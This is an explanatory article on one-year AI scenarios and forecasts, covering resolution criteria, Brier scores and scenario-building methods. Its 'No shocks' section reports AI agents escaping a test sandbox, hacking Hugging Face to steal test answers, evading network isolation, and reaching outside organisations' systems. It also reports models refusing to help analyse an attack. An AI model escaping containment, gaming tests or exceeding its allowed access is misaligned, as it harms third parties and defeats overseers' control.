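# One-year scenarios and forecasts for AI: what they can and cannot support

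## What is a one-year AI scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A one-year AI scenario is a connected account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could develop over roughly the next twelve months, covering what the systems will be able to do, which companies will lead and how governments will respond. It helps people think through how events could fit together, and it may not include any probabilities. A forecast gives a probability, a number or a range for an outcome that others can later check. Research groups, government offices and investors produce both, sometimes in the same document, and readers easily confuse them.

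### One subject, written twice

Take AI coding ability in December 2027. An invented scenario might run like this:

> By the autumn of 2027, AI agents write most of the changes that reach large open-source projects. Volunteer maintainers, who used to read code line by line, now set the agents' priorities on Monday and review the results on Friday. Two software firms stop hiring junior programmers. A third starts hiring them again after an agent's change passes every test but takes down its payment system for a day. Insurers begin to require a human signature on agents' changes.

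Each part of the story leads to the next. Better agents lead people to read less, which lets a fault through, and the fault brings in the insurers. But nobody could tell in January 2028 whether the story had come true, because it doesn't define "most" or specify which projects count as large.

A forecast on the same subject needs a question with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is answered. One candidate is FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether AI-written code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, ahead of the same company's Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The question could then read:

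> Will any AI model score 75% or more on FrontierCode 2.0 by 31 December 2027? The answer is yes if the benchmark's maker or the model's developer publishes such a score by that date, using the same tasks and measure as the 49.1% figure, at any effort setting. Scores on later versions do not count. If the maker withdraws the benchmark first, the question is void. A named judge settles disputes.

A forecaster who answers a question with "60%" has made a forecast, but the question needs precise criteria. For example, *Introducing FrontierCode* describes three nested sets of tasks in the coding company Cognition's benchmark, from the full 150 down to the 50 hardest, and two measures, a pass rate and a score. If the criteria didn't specify which set and measure to use, two people could agree entirely about the state of AI and still disagree about the answer.

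Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer a lot. The research group METR measures AI ability by task time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for success about half the time, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). For success 80% of the time, a survey launched that April used a starting point of 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The definition of success matters just as much. On SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, a solution succeeds if it passes automated tests. But METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly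 half of the test-passing changes from 2024 and 2025 agents, though the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Working forecasters write criteria at this level of detail. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders bet on how quickly the time horizon will double. The rules exclude any AI run that costs more than paying a human for the same work, as well as systems that submit many attempts and keep the best. They also cover the possibility that METR replaces its tasks, and they make Eli Lifland the sole judge.

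### Plausibility against probability

Scenario planners have often held that a story like the one about the maintainers should not carry a probability. They require only that a scenario be plausible, because the future holds too many possibilities, some of which nobody has yet imagined. Shell's planners kept probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s, reasoning that probabilities must add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes and that nobody can complete the list. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for policymakers, also treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope.

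Forecasters reply that people deciding where to put money or staff need to know which future is most likely. They also distrust good stories, because each event added to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it comes true but tends to make it feel more likely. For example, people may rate a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

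That example comes from *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article that tried to combine the two methods. J. Peter Scoblic works on strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock is a political scientist who had studied forecasters for decades. They thought each method was weak where the other was strong. Scenarios give too wide a view. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had just described four possible Chinas of 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", and no government can plan for rise, collapse and everything between. Forecasts had a better record. In a tournament run for US intelligence, Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. But forecasts give too narrow a view, because a tournament question has to pass what the article calls the clairvoyance test: a clairvoyant could answer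 it without asking what it means. A question about whether a naval skirmish will kill at least two Americans by 31 December passes, but policymakers care about how far China will threaten American interests, and a question about that does not pass.

Their remedy is the question cluster. Planners first write the scenarios, then draft for each one a set of precise, short-range questions whose answers would help show whether events are heading that way. For "triumphant China", the questions included whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023 and whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020. No single answer is decisive, but if the forecasts across a cluster all move in one direction, planners have reason to change how much weight they give the scenario, even before any of the events has happened. For the coding scenario, a cluster might combine the FrontierCode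 question with one on the number of junior programming vacancies and another on whether a named insurer excludes unreviewed AI code from its policies.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a pilot project called Foretell, which it describes in *Future Indices*. The project used a crowd's forecasts on near-term questions to make experts' broad predictions about technology and security easier to analyse quantitatively.

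When *Foresight* reprinted the article in 2021 with six commentaries, several of the commentators doubted that the methods could be combined under deep uncertainty. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) summarises their argument that risk can be quantified but uncertainty perhaps cannot. This objection is weaker against a single well-framed question than against a whole scenario. The answers "yes" and "no" cover every possibility, so such a question avoids Shell's difficulty, which arises when someone tries to divide 100% among five scenarios.

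In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move*, Scoblic described a more practical danger: the questions in a cluster may be correlated, so analysts end up looking for the same thing in two places. AI questions are especially prone to this. One strong new model can raise scores on a dozen coding benchmarks in the same week, so a cluster built from those benchmarks amounts to little more than one question.

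Experimental evidence also weakens the planners' case. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated scenario exercise on the coronavirus pandemic and the UK housing market. They asked participants for extreme high and low values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on the group. Answers from the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme values. If people hear "plausible" as "probable", then avoiding probabilities does not stretch their thinking in the way planners have claimed. The result does not favor the forecasters either, since Derbyshire and colleagues want risk assessors to go beyond both words. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, had already argued on conceptual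 grounds that the field should stop treating the two as an either/or choice.

### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an event of the same kind has happened in the past. Tetlock's best forecasters looked it up, adjusted it for whatever was unusual about the case, and kept updating. The hard part is deciding which events count as the same kind. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December (for GPT-5.2, see Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). A forecaster who counts every numbered release would call a new one in the next quarter very likely, while one who counts only whole-number steps, such as GPT-5 to GPT-6, would get a much lower probability from the same history.

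The no-change baseline, a forecast that things will stay as they are, is a minimum standard for other forecasts. In January 2026, the longest task time horizon METR had measured, at 50% success, was about five hours, so the no-change forecast for December was also five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives her median forecast as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, well above the no-change forecast. Beating the baseline is therefore fairly easy for AI coding, but it can be quite hard when forecasting whether a particular bill will pass this year, because most bills don't.

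Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, events the experts called certain happened only 80% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative, because someone can achieve perfect calibration by always giving the base rate, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

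The Brier score rewards calibration and also the willingness to move away from the base rate when there is good reason. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (An older version adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure.) Here are three invented questions about 2027, with invented outcomes:

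| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference | Same, for a no-change forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches 75% on FrontierCode 2.0 | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| A named AI bill becomes law | 30% | No (0) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| A named company ships a named product by June | 90% | No (0) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.31 | 0.33 |

This forecaster favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions, but scored only slightly better than the no-change baseline and worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. The main reason was the 90% forecast on the product, which turned out wrong. At 60%, that question would have scored 0.36, and the average would have been 0.16. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

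### Documents that look a year ahead

Several kinds of publication look a year ahead, and they mix scenario and forecast in different proportions. A narrative scenario tells a single story in dated steps. One example is *AI 2027*, which contained enough concrete claims for a later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026). A government scenario set, like the British one, describes several contrasting futures so that officials can test policies against each. In a forecasting survey, many people answer the same numerical questions and the organisers report the median. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced one such survey, from AI Digest. An annual prediction list, such as the State of AI Report's, is a set of short statements that its compilers mark a year later as hit, partial or miss. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out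 if an event happens, so readers can treat the price as a probability. In one snapshot, Manifold prices implied an 18% chance of a doubling time of under three months.

Even specialists sometimes confuse scenarios with forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported its panel's answers about a set of AI scenarios as the probability of each. A reader objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* that the panel's answers were not probabilities, just as a predicted share of the vote is not a candidate's chance of winning. The institute changed the wording.

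### Why one year

Twelve months is within the range where good forecasters have shown skill, at least in world politics. Scoblic and Tetlock wrote that even the best forecasters become hard to tell from random guessers when predicting three to five years ahead. That limit depends on the subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* later analyzed judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists still beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders.

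A year is long enough in AI, though, that a one-year forecast has to cover systems that do not exist yet. In December 2025 the leading models were GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By November 2026 the models being compared were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, as in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic had released at least three other models in between, and the FrontierCode 2.0 score rose from 32.4% for Fable 5.1 to 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

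The benchmarks may not exist yet either. Cognition launched FrontierCode only in June 2026, so nobody could have written a question about it the previous December. Existing benchmarks can also become too easy to give precise results within the year. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set.

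Legislation moves more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Even documents meant to help governments keep up can lag. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Executive orders and regulators' decisions can arrive much faster, but for major statutes, a one-year scenario is mostly about how laws that legislators have already passed or drafted apply to models nobody had seen at the time.

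## How do analysts build a short-horizon scenario?

Analysts writing a scenario for the coming year must decide early whether to describe one future or several, and whether to attach questions that others can check. The UK Government Office for Science describes several futures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with dates. In August 2026, RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a method for turning scenarios into forecasts.

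### Combining uncertainties

The Government Office for Science built its original AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts and a horizon of 2030. The team first identified drivers, the factors that shape how a scenario unfolds, and kept those that were both very important and very uncertain. There were five of these "critical uncertainties": AI capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each the outline of a possible future.

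Some of those outlines combine outcomes that cannot occur together. To find them, the team checked every pair of outcomes for consistency, a procedure from morphological analysis. People can judge two statements more easily than five, and one inconsistent pair rules out many combinations. For example, if the experts agree that very limited AI is incompatible with AI that runs most office work on its own, the team can drop the eight of the 32 combinations that contain that pair, regardless of their outcomes for safety, ownership and geopolitics. In 2023 this process left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote those up as full narratives. Because the experts did not vote on likelihood, the published five are not necessarily the most probable futures.

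CFG, a European think tank, used the same technique between August 2024 and April 2025 for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, and explained why it rejected particular combinations. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. Nine remained, each a yes-or-no statement with a threshold. A "narrow" US lead, for example, means that the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Nine such statements give 512 combinations. CFG then threw out every combination that contained one of these:

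- a US–China race for strategic advantage through AI, but no AI that can make AI research at least three times faster
- no reliable way to make AI systems share their developers' goals, and again no AI that speeds up research that much
- one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, a narrow US lead over China, and no international safety agreement
- powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse

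Those four rules alone would cut the 512 combinations to 210, but they aren't equally trustworthy. The rule about lead times is close to a matter of logic, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, though the combination could still occur with a Chinese company in front. The rule about a US–China race depends on a theory that governments will not make AI a national security priority until it accelerates its own development. Anyone who doubts the theory would have reason to put those combinations back. The rule about downloadable models is there for convenience. CFG thought such models without misuse were plausible, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. CFG acknowledges that people differ in what they find plausible, and it brought in outside experts to challenge its choices.

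For its June 2026 revision, the Government Office for Science kept the general method but changed the uncertainties. It separated AI's effect on jobs from the use of AI, since heavy use need not mean heavy job losses, which brought the total to six. It merged constraints such as scarce computing power into capability and renamed several of the other uncertainties. It also made the two extremes of each uncertainty the ends of a five-point scale. Slow Burn, one of the new scenarios, gets 1 for capability, 3 for distribution, 4 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for labour displacement and 3 for global cooperation. Even the lowest capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. To better balance risks and opportunities, the team rewrote every narrative and added a scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth, in which people stay involved in most tasks and the economy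 booms.

The scales describe a future in more detail than six pairs of extremes, but they allow 15,625 combinations instead of 64, which is too many to sift through by discussion. The scales also overlap, because the office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it accepts that legal or cultural barriers could keep use low. CFG tried to avoid such overlaps, and left job losses out of its nine factors because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. However, a ministry worried about unemployment would probably want to add job losses back in.

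### Writing one dated story

A scenario writer can also skip the combinations and work out what is likely to happen next, then what would follow from that. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. *AI 2027* used shorter steps. Its team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and continued until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

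For the steps up to the end of 2026, the team relied heavily on trend extrapolation, extending past rates of change in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores into the future. By the team's figures, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 67 times as many. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a public model by late 2025 that took 10²⁷ calculations to train, 50 times as many as GPT-4.

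When a scenario includes numbers, its writers and readers can check them against each other. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so the plot has to include investors who cover the difference. The power figures fit together less well. AI uses 38 gigawatts of peak power worldwide in 2026, including 33 in the United States. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power that year, which would take another 4.6 gigawatts at average efficiency. That leaves almost nothing for Europe, the Gulf and everyone else. The mismatch may come from rounding or from using different dates within the year, and it doesn't change the plot, but readers could not have spotted it in a vaguer scenario.

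The forecast also depends on which curve analysts use to extend past scores. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* questions the AI 2027 team's use of a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to extend scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The reviewer thought the team's assumptions were too aggressive, though the disagreement was fairly small. Over a single year it would usually be smaller still, because curves that fit the same past scores tend to stay close together at first.

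Extrapolation helps little with forecasting politics. In Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said the team asked congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks what they expected, then picked the best guess. An early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, passing. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and the published story has no meaningful AI regulation. The team did not have to predict the 2024 presidential election, since it would know the result before publishing.

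In the story's 2027, AI starts to greatly speed up AI research, and trend lines become much less useful for forecasting. When the writers reached that point, they paused to run war games, in which participants play out how companies and governments might react. They ran about 25 in all. In one, someone suggested using very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors. Two governments could then question each other's leaders about whether they were keeping to a treaty, so a treaty that had looked unenforceable became possible. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about this before the game. More than 100 people then commented on a draft at the end of December 2024, and the team spent a couple of months revising it.

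Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They thought the events they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. This is partly because 2027 was further away, and partly because AI speeds up AI research in their scenario, so progress rises above the earlier trend. An analyst writing about 2027 today therefore can't assume that a short horizon makes a forecast reliable. If AI is already speeding up its own development, last year's rate of progress may be a poor guide to next year's.

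A single story also has to give each event one date, even when its writers have a wide range in mind. When they published *AI 2027*, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They considered setting the whole story about a year later but decided against it, because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time and changed little about the story's implications. Even a simple change of date takes a lot of work because every later step depends on the earlier ones.

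### Turning a scenario into questions

Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus set out Integrated Strategic Forecasting in August 2026. It builds quite directly on Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters. Georgetown's Foretell project later became part of RAND's forecasting work, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022).

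Analysts and the people who will use the work first agree on a topic, a purpose and a timetable. The analysts then write scenarios and break each one into drivers and, if necessary, narrower sub-drivers. For every driver they look for signals, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative defines as specific metrics or events that show how the driver is developing. They turn the signals into forecasting questions, keep the most informative ones, and map each question to its signal and driver. As forecasts change and questions are resolved, the analysts revise the scenarios and brief the decision-makers. They then repeat the process, ideally in step with the organisation's planning calendar.

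In RAND's example of breaking down a question, analysts start with how NATO should position its forces in Poland. They then ask how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027, and divide that into smaller questions, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its offensive armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

The same steps work for AI agents. Here is an invented scenario for 2027:

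> During 2027, large companies shift from using AI agents mainly as assistants to giving them whole jobs. By December, an agent can take on a job that would take an accountant a week, such as matching a quarter's invoices to deliveries, without anyone approving the intermediate steps. The accountant sees the result and a list of the cases the agent could not settle.

To make the outcome checkable, this example counts the scenario as true if a quarter of large companies in a named survey report working this way in December 2027. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science lists four things that hold back the use of AI: social acceptance, reliability, legal liability and the ability of organisations to adapt. The example needs only two drivers, so it uses reliability and legal liability.

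For reliability, a possible signal is METR's task time horizon at 80% success, since a company would hardly leave an agent alone for a week if it failed half the time. The question could be:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will METR publish a time horizon at 80% success that is at least double the highest one it had published by 31 December 2026? Only METR's central estimate counts. If METR changes its set of tasks, both figures must come from the new set. If it publishes no 80% estimate in those six months, the question is void.

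For liability, the signal could be what AI developers promise their business customers in writing:

> By 30 June 2027, will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI publish standard terms that offer business customers at least $1 million in compensation for losses caused by an agent's mistaken action? Coverage that applies only to copyright claims or data breaches does not count, and neither do terms negotiated with a single customer. A named lawyer settles disputes over the answer.

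Both questions close in June, so that analysts can still change the scenario while it is of some use.

### Which questions are worth asking

Analysts could write dozens of questions about that scenario, but forecasters have limited time, so Integrated Strategic Forecasting uses value of information to choose among the questions. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much better a person can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. If a company would buy the same agents whatever figure METR publishes, the figure has no value for that decision.

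It is often hard to put a price on decisions, so a simpler measure is how far the answer can be expected to move the probability of the scenario, *S*:

Value = P(yes) × [P(*S* if yes) − P(*S*)]² + P(no) × [P(*S* if no) − P(*S*)]²

Squaring gives large shifts more weight than small ones. The result also has a concrete meaning: it is the expected improvement in the Brier score of a forecast about *S* once the answer is known. Suppose analysts start by giving the agent scenario a 40% chance. All the numbers in this table are invented:

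| Question | Chance of yes | Scenario if yes | Scenario if no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon doubles | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.0100 |
| A developer offers compensation | 20% | 72% | 32% | 0.0256 |
| One of the three developers releases a new agent | 99% | 40.1% | 30% | 0.0001 |

The compensation question is worth about two and a half times as much as the METR question, although the answer is probably no. A developer that accepted liability for its agents' mistakes would remove one of the main reasons for having a person check every step, so a yes would change analysts' expectations a lot. The question about a new agent is easy to write and settle, but its answer is so predictable that analysts would learn almost nothing from it. A useful question, like a critical uncertainty, therefore has to be both important and in doubt.

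The two middle columns are the weak point because they come from judgement, and people may not have thought much about how the scenario's chances would change if a developer altered its contracts. Timing also matters. A company that sets its budget in May can't use an answer that arrives in June, but a big change in the forecast before May could still help.

Suppose June ends with METR's figure doubled and no offer of compensation. If the two answers are independent evidence about the scenario, their effects nearly cancel out, and its probability moves from 40% to about 41%. The scenario's text needs much more revision than that small change suggests, because agents have become more reliable but companies still carry the risk of mistakes themselves. The analysts might now write a version in which an agent does the accountant's week of work and a manager signs off each stage, then look for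 signals of that. Integrated Strategic Forecasting includes this kind of revision whenever an answer is surprising or contradicts one of the scenario's key assumptions.

RAND ran its own forecasting platform from 2024 to 2026, with several thousand participants, but has since closed it and now works with commercial platforms and expert panels. According to Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026), RAND is trying out an AI forecasting system that is also called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. When *The Economist* asked about Iran, the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. That forecast had not gone through the vetting of inputs and outputs that is customary when government agencies commission forecasts. Automated forecasting could let analysts update a large map of questions every week with little effort, but they would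 still have to decide which questions belong on it. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise present forecasting as adding to scenario planning and other established techniques rather than replacing them.

### What changes at twelve months

The time it takes to build a scenario matters far more at one year than at five. CFG needed about eight months and had to keep updating its scenarios for new developments. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year. An analyst who started in January on either schedule would publish a scenario for that year around August. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo described much quicker exercises in which each participant writes a scenario in three hours. The group then tapes the scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest AI progress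 to the slowest, and spends an hour reading and discussing them.

A short horizon weakens the method of combining uncertainties the most, because the extremes have little time to develop in a year. The main turning points in the Government Office for Science's scenarios come late. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and in Transformation Economy AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. These scenarios would therefore be hard to tell apart in 2027.

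To build scenarios that differ substantially within twelve months, analysts need uncertainties that will resolve by a known date, such as an election or a court ruling. CFG included the 2024 US presidential election in its list of 25 factors, but left it out of the final nine because it mattered mainly through its effects on other things. In a scenario for 2025 written in the summer of 2024, the election would have been one of the first factors to keep. Even at one year, the method makes analysts consider combinations they might otherwise have missed, such as very capable AI that few companies trust.

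A short horizon mostly helps when writing a dated story, because trend lines are most reliable over the first few steps and there are fewer steps to get wrong. But a mistaken guess about a law or an election still affects everything after it, and readers see no alternative. Kokotajlo suggests that people who disagree each write a scenario and look for the point where the two diverge. That point is also a good source of forecasting questions, since the two writers expect different things to happen there and can soon find out who was right.

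Integrated Strategic Forecasting makes better use of such disagreements than either of the other methods, because analysts can revise the scenarios during the year as the answers come in. It also takes a good deal more work and has some of the narrowness that Scoblic and Tetlock saw in forecasts. For instance, public trust in AI agents could matter more than any contract, yet analysts might not be able to write a good question about it that closes by June. The method can't yet be judged on a full year's experience, because RAND and Metaculus published it only in August 2026 and no one-year scenario started since then has reached its end date.

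## What do these scenarios hold fixed?

Every scenario holds some things fixed so that its writers can concentrate on the rest. Writers choose some of these assumptions deliberately and make others without noticing. Readers who disagree with an assumption can adjust for it, but if it is unstated, they have to find it first.

### No shocks

Forecasters rarely state their assumption that nothing unexpected will interrupt AI development. They make it whenever they extend a trend line, because the line doesn't allow for weeks when a company stops training. The assumption is convenient because there are too many possible shocks to list and each one is unlikely. The Government Office for Science leaves it to readers to consider shocks, suggesting that they use its scenarios to test plans against unanticipated ones.

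In February 2026 it also seemed reasonable to assume that AI companies would not slow down over safety concerns. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had just dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety controls, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Five months later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The models were taking a test of hacking ability on machines whose only outside connection was an internal server for installing software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026)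 reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds took part in the attack. The AI 2027 team had expected AI to become good at hacking, but in early 2026 they were still unsure how well AI systems could hack on their own.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out, because an outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had told the models there was no connection. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed them. A forecaster who predicted in May that this would happen within a year could not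 have known that it already had.

Both companies then slowed some of their training, though less than the phrase "paused training" suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI would not say when the pause began, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, but Kahn puts the start in late July.

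Accounts differ on how much training Anthropic paused. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, limited to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, and says most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

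OpenAI's new controls soon proved insufficient. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline sent queries to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. The company again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

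On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. This delay was deliberate, whereas a scenario writer could have treated the summer's pauses as accidents.

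These interruptions probably did little harm to forecasts of AI ability. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, and the first covered only part of its training. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Someone who had extended the previous year's trend and ignored possible pauses was therefore more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

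Assumptions about how companies behave did worse. In Take-Off, the fastest of the British scenarios, competition leads developers to neglect safety, but in 2026 two of the leading developers gave up some speed for safety, if only for weeks at a time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions. That would also help forecasters, because the effects of a rule are easier to predict than an executive's judgement. Under one such rule, OpenAI staff are now expected to pause an activity that sets off a top-priority alert from the company's monitoring system if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. With rules like this in place, a scenario for 2027 should probably treat short pauses as routine.

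### Government policy

The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it would make. If a scenario already included a British law making developers liable for their agents' mistakes, for example, officials could not easily tell how much of the outcome came from the law, or compare it with a different law.

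This is a good reason, but the assumption makes the scenarios' conclusions conditional. The office warns that AI could cause serious and potentially existential harm "without government intervention", and repeating the warning without that condition presents a test as a prediction. The scenarios are written for people who could stop them from coming true. The assumption matters little over a single year, since major laws usually take longer than that, but it is much less realistic over the four years to 2030.

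The exclusion applies only to Britain. Other governments can act in the scenarios, and in Augmented Growth international standards keep AI systems mostly secure.

*AI 2027* has no meaningful AI regulation either, but this was its team's best guess about what Washington would do, so it is a forecast that can turn out wrong. That forecast looked right in 2025, when US policy was shifting from safety towards growth. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of Claude Fable over cybersecurity concerns, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Two weeks later the two sides agreed that the model could return, and Anthropic added a safeguard that made it refuse more requests.

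The suspension lasted only two weeks, but restrictions on what models may do can have effects that are hard to foresee. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models refused, so it turned to one from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. Alex Stamos, an executive at the AI security company Corridor, blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use in defence. A scenario that held US policy fixed would have left out one possible reason for companies to choose Chinese models.

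### Computing power and investment

Scenario writers usually assume that computing power and investment will keep growing at something like the recent rate. Past figures are easy to extend, and over one year the assumption is fairly safe, because companies have already ordered or begun to build much of what they will use. *AI 2027* stated its growth assumptions as numbers that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a review by the same authors, found that computing power was mostly on pace in 2025. Investment also kept growing. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

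The possible exception was the largest single training run. The authors guessed, with very little confidence, that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. So a scenario can correctly predict total computing power but still be wrong about how companies use it.

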